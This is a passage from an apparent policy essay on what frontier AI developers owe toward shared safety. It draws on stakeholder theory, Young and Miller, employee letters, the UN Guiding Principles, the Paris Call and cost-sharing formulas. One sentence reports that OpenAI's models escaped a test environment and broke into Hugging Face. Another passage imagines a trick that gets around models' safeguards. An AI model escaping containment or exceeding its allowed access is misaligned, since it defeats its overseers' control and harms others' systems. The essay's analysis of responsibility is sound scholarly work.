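OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) makes much the same argument. It lists shared losses, such as damage to public trust in the whole industry, among the factors that help rivals cooperate. It also says companies cooperate more readily when they have little to lose if a rival doesn't cooperate, and when the rival has little to gain. Neither condition holds in a close race between frontier developers, because a company that skips months of testing may take its rivals' customers.

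It is unclear how far AI companies share a reputation. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found capabilities like those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. But the officials were reacting to what OpenAI's model could do, not to Anthropic's reputation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Nolan, the breach appears to have alarmed people across the labs, but that does not show that customers or investors thought worse of OpenAI's rivals.

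A shared reputation can also lead companies to behave badly. If the public blames every company for one company's accident, they all have a reason to keep accidents quiet. A careful company might instead try to show that it is different, perhaps by publishing the results of outside tests. Once customers can tell it from a careless competitor, an accident at the competitor may bring it business, and it no longer has a selfish reason to help that competitor. Self-interest is therefore a reasonable argument for some joint safety work, but an unreliable basis for a duty.

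### Young's four tests

The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued for a form of responsibility that does not depend on self-interest. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she considered the workers who make clothes in dangerous factories for low pay. Shoppers, brands and many others involved follow accepted rules and intend no harm, but together they keep the system going. In Young's view, everyone who contributes to such a process shares responsibility for changing it. This does not make them guilty, and they can meet the responsibility only by acting with others.

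The AI race has a similar structure. Each developer can say that it is acting lawfully and only keeping up with the others, but together they expose people to a danger that none of the developers would have chosen. Young was writing about injustice, though, so her account applies to AI only if it is unjust to impose this danger on people who have no say in it.

She proposed four tests of what each party should do. The power test is how much influence a party has over the process, and the privilege test is how much it benefits and whether it could give something up without serious hardship. The interest test is whether it would gain from change. The test of collective ability is whether it can draw on existing organisations or relationships to act with others.

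| | Leading lab | Small lab | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | High, because rivals try to match its releases | Low over the pace of the race, though it could cause an accident itself | High, because developers cannot train models without chips |
| Privilege | High, though it has committed much of its money to suppliers | Low, with little money or staff to spare | High, since it profits whichever developer wins |
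| Interest in change | Mixed, because it fears an accident but wants to stay ahead | Fairly strong, because it cannot afford a long race | Weak, because a slower race would probably mean fewer sales |
| Collective ability | High, since it has only a few close rivals to persuade | Low alone, but it can join what others set up | High, because it deals with most developers |

The leading lab would owe the widest range of contributions, including staff, access to its models and an effort to bring its rivals to an agreement. The small lab would owe less money, but it should still make its own models safe, adopt common tests and report incidents, because one careless developer can undo the work of the rest.

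The tests make the most difference for the chip maker. It trains no frontier models, so a court would rarely hold it liable for what one did. But under Young's tests it has a large responsibility, because it could fund research on verification or design chips that help inspectors check how a buyer is using them. It also has the least reason to volunteer. Young recognised that the parties with the most power often gain from leaving things as they are, and she expected others to put pressure on them.

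Young included the victims among those others because they have the strongest interest in change. Giving the Malawian farmer any responsibility may seem harsh, though the power test would keep her share very small. A more practical problem is that Young gave the tests no weights, so two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about what the chip maker should pay.

### Duties that fall to whoever can act

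In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller examined the idea that a duty to help falls on whoever is best able to act. If a swimmer gets into trouble off a crowded beach, for example, the strongest swimmer nearby seems to have a duty to go in, even if they didn't cause the problem or gain anything from it.

Miller thought that ability mattered but was not enough by itself. Somebody may have pushed the swimmer in, and the person best able to help may also face the greatest danger. Miller therefore considered several links between a party and a problem, including having caused it, being to blame for it, belonging to the same community as the victims and being able to put it right. When these links point to different parties, we have to judge which is strongest.

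A frontier developer has mostly the same duties whether they are based on causation or on ability, because it builds the models and understands them best. A rich oil company could also pay for safety research, but its only connection to the problem is its ability to help, which also connects it to malaria and hunger. Governments can pay too, and they can compel others to pay. Ability is therefore not a reason to ask AI companies in particular for money.

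This view singles out AI companies for contributions that only they can make, such as incident reports and access to unreleased models. If only one company can give an urgent warning, and doing so would burden it little, it surely has a duty to warn, regardless of who should fund research.

### The employees' letter

Employees are stakeholders in both senses, because the company affects their lives and cannot build models without them. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable. According to The Hill, they asked the companies to support open criticism and stop using agreements that prevented it.

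A much larger group warned the American government in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said competitive pressure discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing development. They did not specify the tools or ask any company to slow down immediately.

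The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it was published, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A rough estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was the only leading developer clearly missing from the list.

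The signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but who signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government, but neither company's statement promised money or staff, or named conditions under which the company would slow down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. On the day the letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders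 just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording. That makes it hard to treat the letter simply as employees pressuring their employers. A reader of thezvi's blog doubted that it would change policy, arguing that staff letters work best when they press management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters give them cover to act.

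Critics also accused the signatories of passing over their own responsibility. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* blames the industry for convincing itself and much of Washington that nobody can stop. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) had already made a similar complaint about a different letter, organised at Stanford and signed by economists, AI researchers and some AI executives. He wrote that it called for guardrails without saying who would pay for them. *Pacing the Frontier* does not say who would pay for its guardrails either.

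The signatories can fairly reply to Sinofsky that a company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a less careful one. But that doesn't explain why the companies offered so little. Each could have promised to slow down if its main rivals did the same and let inspectors check. Such a promise would have required almost nothing of a company unless the others matched it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. An OpenAI signatory pointed out that competition law may be an obstacle, which is a good reason to want the government's help with any agreement.

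Young's power test suggests that the criticism applies more to signatories with more power. An engineer who signs under her own name and argues for caution at work may have done most of what she can. A chief executive who signs the same letter still decides what his company trains, whom it lets inspect its models and how much it spends on safety.

### Managers with too many masters

The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that a manager who must serve every stakeholder has no clear objective. Stakeholder theory has no rule for trading one group's interests against another's, so the manager can defend almost any decision and nobody can hold him to account.

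Suppose a developer's board is considering a three-month delay for testing. The delay would harm shareholders by 20 units, employees by 5 and customers by 10, and would spare people abroad 40 units of expected harm. If the board counts everyone equally, the delay has a net benefit of 5, so the company should wait. If it counts people abroad at half weight, the delay has a net loss of 15, so the company should release the model. Directors could therefore decide what they want to do and then choose weights that justify it.

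Jensen wanted managers to maximise the company's long-term market value, and to treat stakeholders well when this served that aim. He accepted that the rule fails when a company imposes costs on others without paying for them, and left that problem to governments. The danger from frontier AI is largely of this kind, so his alternative is weakest against the harms from which the farmer most needs protection.

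His own standard also leaves managers a lot of freedom. No one can calculate what a year of safety research will do to a company's value in 2040, so a director could defend either funding it or cutting it. Freeman answers that stakeholders' interests have to move in the same general direction over time, and that a good manager looks for ways to make them do so. This is optimistic about a case like the delay, where somebody must lose. A stronger reply is to turn the most important claims into fixed limits, such as a rule against releasing a model that fails a given test, so that directors don't have to weigh those claims against others.

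### What companies did after promising to serve stakeholders

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement with 181 signatories that committed its members to serve all their stakeholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita investigated what followed.

For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked each company who had approved its decision to sign the statement. Only one of the 48 that replied said its board had. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives had not expected to change much. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they reviewed the governance documents of more than 100 of the companies. Those that had updated their guidelines had generally not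 improved the position of stakeholders other than shareholders. When shareholders asked how companies would carry out the statement, most companies answered that it required no changes.

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel, examines more than 100 sales of companies to private equity buyers in states whose laws let directors consider stakeholders' interests. The directors obtained higher prices for shareholders, and often benefits for executives and themselves, but very little protection for workers or anyone else. Defenders of the companies can say that formal documents are a poor guide to conduct, and that the companies needed no changes because they already treated stakeholders well. The sales are stronger evidence than the documents because they involve actual conduct, though selling a company is an unusual decision and may not show how its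 managers behave from day to day.

Bebchuk and Tallarita attribute the results to incentives, since shareholders elect the directors and executives' pay depends heavily on the share price. This explanation applies only partly to Anthropic and OpenAI, because their charters state a public purpose and outside shareholders do not control either board. Their leaders therefore have more freedom to keep a promise to stakeholders, but this structure does not let stakeholders enforce one.

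Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that such promises reduce the pressure for laws that would protect stakeholders better. This objection is weaker against the employees' letter, because its signatories asked the US government to act. But that government answers to American voters, and people in Malawi would depend on other countries to secure them a say in how the tools worked.

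## How the duty changes when the actor is a company and not a state

Diplomats and economists have argued for decades about what a powerful country owes the rest of the world. Frontier developers resemble such countries in that they have grown quickly with the help of arrangements that other people maintain. But a company has no citizens, cannot pass laws, and has to obey a government that can, so these arguments don't apply to it directly.

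### What a powerful state owes

In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, then the American deputy secretary of state, gave a speech in New York about China's growing influence. China had already joined the main international bodies, and he wanted it to help keep them going. Put as premises and a conclusion, Zoellick's *Whither China* (2005) comes to this:

1. China has grown rich in an open international system.
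2. It still needs that system, because it cannot develop at home without peace abroad and open markets.
3. China is now so large that the system will weaken without its help.
4. A country that owes its success to a system, and has the power to help sustain it, should do so.
5. Therefore China has a responsibility to strengthen the system.

The moral argument depends on the fourth premise. Zoellick came closest to stating it when he said that all nations pursue their own interests, but responsible stakeholders also work to sustain the system behind their prosperity. He wanted China to crack down on counterfeiting, explain its military spending, help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and take some responsibility for the crisis in Sudan rather than just buy its oil. He also warned that China could not take its access to the American market for granted. According to Paul in *US-China relations*,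 this warning provoked anger.

The political scientist Aaron Friedberg thought the speech relied less on morality than it seemed to. In *What Does It Take for China to Be a "Responsible Stakeholder"?*, he traced its argument to two claims about China's own interests. The first is that China needs a calm world, which nobody can maintain without its help against terrorism, new diseases and energy shocks. The second is that China's growing power worries other countries, which may try to hold it back unless its conduct reassures them.

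Zoellick later said that the idea covered everyone who benefits from the system, including the United States, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In a speech published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), he complained that America had been "squandering international capital". A party that demands contributions from others may fall short itself, but the others still owe theirs.

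Zoellick was asking a rising country to help, while the economist Charles Kindleberger was more concerned with the country at the top. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was both able and willing to steady the world economy. That meant keeping its markets open to goods that others could not sell, continuing to lend abroad in bad times, and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had done this before the First World War but could no longer afford to. The United States could afford to but was unwilling, and it raised its tariffs.

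Kindleberger's leading power is like company A when A found the safety test worth buying alone, because steadying the world economy costs the leading power a great deal and helps everyone. Kindleberger thought one country had to do this, but two political scientists challenged him in the 1980s. Robert Keohane argued that international institutions can keep cooperation going after the leading power has declined, and Duncan Snidal argued that a few large states can share the cost, as A and B did when they paid 50 each. Kindleberger's evidence is also limited, since it comes mainly from a single depression whose causes economists still dispute.

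In the 1992 climate treaty, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every country should help protect the climate but rich countries should take the lead. Rich countries had produced most of the greenhouse gases until then and had more money and technology.

The principle was hard to apply. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for a fixed list of richer countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against such a deal, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China had no target, and within about ten years it was emitting more carbon dioxide than any other country. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments dropped the fixed list and let each country set its own target.

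A country may also ask why it should help maintain rules that others wrote. American and British officials did most to design the main international financial institutions in 1944, five years before the People's Republic of China existed. Defenders of the system reply that China chose to join and benefited greatly, but a country that stayed outside would have given up much of its trade, so the choice was not entirely free. If the rules favour those who wrote them, a latecomer might reasonably contribute less than a full share until it has a say in changing them. Zoellick partly met this objection by inviting China to help shape the future system.

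### Putting a company in the state's place

Zoellick's first premise holds for most frontier developers. They sell to customers in many countries, raise money from foreign investors, and train their models on chips made in stages across several countries. Governments work to protect this trade and investment. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains, covering transport networks, energy infrastructure and logistics, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The signatories were all states, but AI companies will be among the first to benefit if the agreement works.

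The second premise, which appeals to the actor's long-term need for a stable world, is weaker for a company. A country expects to exist in fifty years and cannot move somewhere else, while a company may fail long before then and its shareholders can sell tomorrow. Friedberg's other reason is stronger for a company, because a government alarmed by a company can regulate it, break it up or take it over, which nobody could do to China.

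No developer matters as much to the whole international system as China does, so the third premise is true of companies only in narrow areas. For example, only the developer can let testers examine an unreleased model. A developer's lead may also last only until a rival's next release, whereas Britain led the world economy for decades, and paying for everyone's safety might end that lead sooner. Snidal's small group of contributors therefore suits the AI industry better than Kindleberger's single leader.

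The fourth premise changes most. A democratic government that makes a sacrifice for the international system has to justify it to voters, and it can spread the cost across all taxpayers. A chief executive has no mandate from voters to make such sacrifices, as Milton Friedman complained. His objection would rule out applying many of Zoellick's demands of China to companies. Few people would want OpenAI to have a policy on Sudan, for example. The objection is weaker against a narrower duty. A developer could have a duty to help sustain the arrangements that safe AI depends on, such as testing and early warning, mainly by providing things that governments cannot get elsewhere.

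The climate principle also needs changes. Carbon dioxide from a century ago still warms the planet, so a country's past emissions matter. Most old AI models go out of use, except those that anyone can download. A developer's current work and finances are therefore better grounds than its past for asking it to do more. A fixed list of rich developers would also go out of date much faster than Kyoto's list of countries did, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown. Legislators could avoid this by setting a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or revenue, above which any company must contribute more.

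Smaller developers could reasonably pay less under such a scheme. But they shouldn't be held to a lower standard of care, because a small company, unlike a small emitter of carbon dioxide, could cause a disaster by itself.

The largest developers can hardly complain that others wrote the rules, because they often help write them. OpenAI, for instance, helped word the employees' letter. Small developers and Chinese companies have more reason to complain when asked to adopt tests that a few American companies designed. So do countries with no frontier developer, whose people would have to live with whatever risk the tests allowed.

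### A state and a company compared

| | State | Frontier developer | Effect on the company's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A democratic government answers to voters | Directors answer to shareholders, founders or a trust | It has less authority to choose causes on the public's behalf |
| Taxes and laws | It can make everyone within its borders pay and obey | It can spend only its own money and bind others only by contract | It cannot end free riding by itself |
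| Treaties | It can join them, and they bind the next government too | It can sign only declarations and contracts | Its promises need legal backing if they are to last |
| Lifespan and ownership | It usually lasts for generations | It may fail, merge or change hands within months | Long-term promises need money set aside, or terms that bind a buyer |
| Competitors | Rivals can hurt it but rarely end its existence | It may lose customers within weeks of a delay | Costly restraint depends partly on what rivals do |
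| Competition law | It is largely exempt when it governs | It may break the law by agreeing with rivals to slow down | Some joint action needs a government's permission |
| Technical knowledge | It often relies on what developers tell it | It knows its own models best | It owes more information than a state could supply |
| Home government | It has no government above it | It must obey orders on exports, secrecy and security | It may be unable to do what it owes to people abroad |

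A company cannot make up for most of these differences by growing richer. Anthropic took in more money in the third quarter of 2026 than Sierra Leone's economy produces in a year. Yet Sierra Leone can vote at the United Nations, join a treaty, and pass a law that requires companies operating there to report accidents.

A home government can also make a company's duty easier to meet. If the US government ordered every American developer to admit outside testers, none would lose ground to another American company by complying. The order could also protect them from charges of collusion. A company that says competition keeps it from acting alone therefore has a weak excuse if it lobbies against such an order.

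Other governments can make demands too. Zoellick's warning about the American market was a delicate matter between two great powers, but countries routinely set conditions on what foreign companies may sell. The European Union, which has a large market, can refuse entry to a model whose developer won't allow testing. Malawi could pass the same rule but would have much less leverage, and the rule would not protect Malawians from a model misused elsewhere.

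### Protect, respect and remedy

The best-known attempt to divide duties between states and companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Although the principles create no new legal obligations, governments and companies often cite them.

Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by others, including companies, through laws, policies and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. States should also make sure that victims can get a hearing and redress, and companies should help put right the harm they cause or contribute to.

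A company's responsibility does not depend on what its government does. Ruggie expected companies to respect rights even where the state failed to enforce them or had no law protecting them, which is more than Milton Friedman asked. He also expected companies to look for problems before anyone complained. They should assess the effects of their activities, act on what they find, check whether the action worked, and report publicly on what they did. For a frontier developer, this would include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release and tracking serious incidents afterwards.

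"Respect" therefore requires a company to do things as well as refrain from them. Whether it requires a company to contribute to shared safety depends on how the company is connected to the harm. The principles cover harm that a company causes, harm it contributes to, and harm directly linked to its products or services through a business relationship. In the last case, a company should use whatever influence it has and try to gain more if it has too little, perhaps by working with others. A cloud company that rents chips to a reckless developer would thus have to press the developer to improve.

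Suppose a developer discovers that a trick for getting around its own model's safeguards also works on two rivals' models. It must fix its own model. If it has already published the trick, or its model has been revealing it to users, it has contributed to the danger and should help the rivals too. But if it has kept the trick to itself and has no dealings with the rivals, it is not clearly involved in any harm their models do. Most people would still say it ought to warn them, since sending a message takes so little effort, but they would need a different argument, such as Miller's point about the person best placed to help.

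Under the Guiding Principles, companies may also choose to promote human rights, but this does not make up for a failure to respect them. A developer could not excuse a careless release by pointing to its grants for university research.

Ruggie deliberately kept companies' responsibility narrow. In 2003 a group of UN experts had proposed that companies should promote, secure and protect human rights within their "spheres of influence". Many governments and business groups opposed the proposal, and the UN's Commission on Human Rights declined to adopt it. Ruggie thought that the phrase confused influence with responsibility, and that the proposal might lead governments to leave their own duties to companies. The philosopher Florian Wettstein has argued that Ruggie's view is too narrow, because a company with enough power to improve people's situation can owe them help even if it has not harmed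 them.

Ruggie's division works well for most of the relevant contributions. Testing, incident reports and some joint work on common dangers fall under the responsibility to respect human rights, because a developer cannot look after people abroad without them. The division gives little support to a duty to fund basic research. Wettstein's view would support such a duty, but like a duty based on ability alone, it doesn't distinguish AI safety from other good causes.

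### Companies that take over political tasks

Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, who study management, have argued since 2007 that large companies already do some of the work of governments. Companies can move production and money between countries, which makes them hard for a single state to regulate, and some states can't or won't protect their own people. Companies have filled these gaps by running schools and clinics or setting rules for an industry. After governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests in the early 1990s, environmental groups and timber businesses set up the Forest Stewardship Council to certify wood from well-managed forests.

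Scherer and Palazzo conclude that such companies are political actors. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that power is legitimate when those who use it can justify it in open discussion with the people it affects. In their view, a company that makes decisions for the public should do more than obey the law and give to charity. It should also explain its decisions, listen to objections and be prepared to change them.

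This describes frontier developers quite well. No international body decides which models are safe to release or who may use their most dangerous capabilities, so developers make these decisions for people all over the world. On this view, a developer should open those decisions to outsiders, including people from countries where it has few customers, and should help build the missing public bodies.

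Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty objected in *Accountable to Whom?* (2018) that the proposal gives companies the wrong role. A company is supposed to answer to the public, but if it helps set policy, it also gets to hold others to account. They would keep companies out of policymaking and leave it to organisations that really represent the people affected. A developer could still hand over test results and lend its engineers, but it would have no vote on what counts as a pass.

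Other critics doubt that states are as weak as Scherer and Palazzo suggest. The case of AI supports them, because the American government made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks. Governments have plenty of power over the developers in their own countries, but they lack agreement with one another and, in some cases, the will to act. Companies that step in where governments haven't acted may even prolong the inaction, since a government can cite their voluntary tests as a reason not to require any.

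Hussain and Moriarty are right about votes, but their solution takes time. Few organisations can claim to represent everyone a frontier model might harm, and developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. A developer could reasonably run a temporary scheme if it promised to hand it over to a suitable public body once one existed. The promise would be more convincing if the developer did not lobby against creating that body.

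### The Paris Call

In November 2026 several states and companies signed the same set of promises, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a political declaration without the force of a treaty. It concluded a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France held with about fifty participants, some by video, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the head of the French developer Mistral AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary also took part.

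The Call's signatories accepted responsibility "based on their role in this ecosystem", which is a version of common but differentiated responsibilities. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Some of the Call's promises are much firmer than others.

| Who | Firmer promises | Weaker statements |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies together | Set up a common framework for testing models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | See value in better incident reporting, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
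| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Recognise a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders |
| Developers of frontier models | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; acknowledge the danger when people strip the safeguards from a model |

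Governments and developers each mostly promised what only they could do. A company cannot write the law on damages or protect another company's whistleblowers from prosecution, and a government cannot easily install a shutdown mechanism in a model it does not run. The text also lists several contributions to shared safety, such as a public collection of testing methods and results, but nobody promised money, staff or computing power to produce them.

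The promise to shut models down is perhaps the most useful, because it covers models that the public has never seen. It applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover downloaded copies. The developer also decides when to use it. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that the Call has no sanctions, no deadlines and no international authority that can order a suspension. The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

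The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch list from a day later has nine states and nine companies.

| | On both lists | On one list only |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom (Dutch list) |
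| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI (Canadian list) |

Canadian officials noted that their list was still changing, so the three extra states may have confirmed their signatures later. The wording also differs: the Dutch version and the French version, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. This matters for companies that might slow down only if they could check that their rivals had done so too.

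The long list of companies is also less impressive than it looks, because some of them may not be frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly are, but Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. The promises that apply only to "developers of frontier models" may not bind such companies at all.

Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris Call when the Canadian technology site BetaKit reported on it. All four can read whatever the signatories publish without publishing anything themselves. The United States does join agreements on AI when they suit it. Less than a week later, it signed the supply-chain declaration, which Britain and Japan also joined, and Anews reports that the Netherlands was expected to follow. But that declaration protects the production of AI, while the Paris Call is mostly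 about AI's dangers.

The American government's absence matters even for the American companies that signed. They promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and their own authority has not agreed to set any under the Call. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to give AI a prominent place when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so they would at least be present for the discussion.

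### When the home government objects to a warning

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a flaw that would let someone take over the controllers that run water pumps in forty countries. The developer's engineers think someone else's model could find the same flaw within six months. The developer tells the American government, which asks it not to tell anyone abroad.

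A state that knew of such a danger would have some established duties. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters that killed more than 40 sailors. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention requiring states to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross their borders. That duty falls on the state, not on the company that runs the reactor. Neither precedent covers a software flaw exactly, but both suggest that the American government should pass on the warning.

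The developer's first duty is therefore to tell its own government quickly and completely. If the government then warns the others, the developer has probably done enough. If the government objects to warning them, what the developer should do next depends largely on why.

The government may want a short delay while the manufacturer repairs the controllers. The developer should agree, since an early announcement would help attackers more than the people running the pumps. Security researchers commonly give manufacturers about 90 days for the same reason.

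The government may instead worry that a warning would reveal too much. The developer could then propose telling water companies to disconnect a certain type of controller from the internet, without describing the flaw. Suppose an attack would do 300 units of damage and has a 20% chance of happening if everyone keeps quiet. The vague warning gives attackers a hint, which raises the chance to 30%, but enough water companies take precautions that an attack would do only 100 units of damage.

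| | Chance of an attack | Damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 20% | 300 | 60 |
| Vague warning | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The warning halves the expected damage even though it makes an attack more likely. Silence would be better only if the warning raised the chance of an attack above 60%. The government may know more about the attackers than the developer does, so the developer should take the government's estimate of that chance seriously. But the developer probably knows more about how soon another model could find the flaw, and it should insist that the government hear its estimate too.

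The developer faces a much harder choice if the government wants to keep the flaw for its own spies. That may help American security, but it exposes people in the other countries to a risk they haven't agreed to. A request does not oblige the developer to stay silent, but the developer could lose contracts and goodwill in Washington by refusing. A company that needs government approval for its next release may also find it hard to tell a request from an order.

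A legal order changes the developer's position again. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that faces conflicting demands should obey the law and look for ways to honour human rights as far as it can. The developer could challenge the order in court, ask for an end date, or seek permission to tell the manufacturer, whose repair would protect every country without a public announcement. It could also decline to help the government use the flaw.

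If all this failed and many lives were at stake, an executive might be morally justified in breaking the law. People have admired officials who leaked warnings of great dangers. But this would be an unwise general rule for companies. An executive sees only part of the evidence, and a company free to ignore security law whenever its leaders felt sure of their judgement would be dangerous in other ways. The case for disobedience is stronger if the danger comes from the developer's own model than if the model has found a fault in somebody else's product, because a developer that obeyed would be hiding a risk it had created.

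The Paris Call recognises the value of companies and governments sharing "timely information" with each other about serious incidents, but it does not commit companies to warning a foreign government against their home government's wishes. A developer that kept silent could say that it had broken no promise. Before any emergency, developers could agree with their home governments which general warnings they may send abroad and how quickly an official must decide about the rest.

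### Which duties a company can take on

Companies have the same duty as states not to endanger people in other countries. They also have a duty to warn those people of danger, within the limits that a home government may lawfully set. A developer may owe a faster warning than a state would, because it usually learns of the danger first. It also shares a state's duty not to undermine common institutions it benefits from, for example by moving its training to a country with no rules.

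It is more reasonable to ask the main developers to share costs than to ask one to bear them alone. Kindleberger's leading power could pay out of taxes for decades, but a developer that paid alone might soon lose its lead. Similarly, a single developer may not owe long restraint, but it should at least promise to slow down if its rivals do too. A government would expect a vote on common rules, but a developer should supply evidence and expertise and leave the decision to others.

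Some of a state's duties do not pass to companies. A developer has no authority to decide how countries should divide the benefits of AI, to speak for the people of Malawi, or to force a rival to pay. If governments neglect these tasks, the developer can press them to act and should not obstruct them, but if it took over the tasks itself, it would be governing people who never chose it. OpenAI cannot make Google keep the promises in the Paris Call, but the European Union could require much the same of both companies as a condition of selling their models in Europe.

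## How a fair share could be worked out

If the European Union made developers pay towards shared safety as a condition of selling there, it would have to tell each of them how much. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has set the total budget. Call the budget B, and let m<sub>i</sub> be company i's score on some measure, such as revenue. With n companies, company i pays

P<sub>i</sub> = B × m<sub>i</sub> / (m<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub> + … + m<sub>n</sub>).

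Choosing the measure is the hard part, because it reopens the dispute about why companies owe anything.

### One budget, three bills

Suppose shared safety needs $1 billion a year from three invented companies, unrelated to those in the earlier example. Company A has revenue of $60 billion but spends all of it, mostly on its next model. Company B has revenue of $30 billion and a profit of $8 billion. Company C is small and careless, with revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $2 billion, and its models account for most of the expected harm.

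| Measure | Shares of A, B and C | A pays ($ million) | B pays ($ million) | C pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60%, 30%, 10% | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Profit | 0%, 80%, 20% | 0 | 800 | 200 |
| Expected harm | 10%, 30%, 60% | 100 | 300 | 600 |

Dividing the bill by expected harm fits the view that a company owes for the risk it creates, while dividing it by profit fits the view that those who gain most owe most, at least when the gain comes from public knowledge. Under the principle of fair play, a company's share would instead depend on what it would lose if the shared work stopped. Revenue suits the stakeholder view best, because a company with high sales usually affects many people and has influence over its rivals. The fit is rough, since a model might also harm people who never bought anything. Shareholder primacy supports none of the three rules. Milton Friedman would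 have told the companies to wait for a legislature to set a charge and then pay it.

A would argue for the profit rule and C for the revenue rule. B would accept either the revenue rule or the expected-harm rule, since it pays 300 under both. A compromise is possible, but it is also a moral choice. If half the bill depended on revenue and half on expected harm, A would pay 350, B 300 and C 350. C, the careless company, would then pay the same as A, a careful company with six times its sales.

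The rule also raises the other companies' bills when one company becomes safer. Suppose C halves the expected harm from its models. The shares are now 10, 30 and 30 out of 70. C's bill falls from 600 to about 429, but A's rises from 100 to about 143 and B's from 300 to about 429, although neither has changed anything. A government could avoid this by charging a fixed rate, say $10 million for each point of harm. C would then pay 300 and the others would pay what they paid before, but the fund would collect only 700. Legislators have to decide whether to fix the total or the rate.

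Accountants can check revenue fairly easily, but a company can shrink its profit by buying more chips, and nobody can measure expected harm very precisely. Schemes in other industries mostly use things that can be counted.

### Influenza: paying to use a shared network

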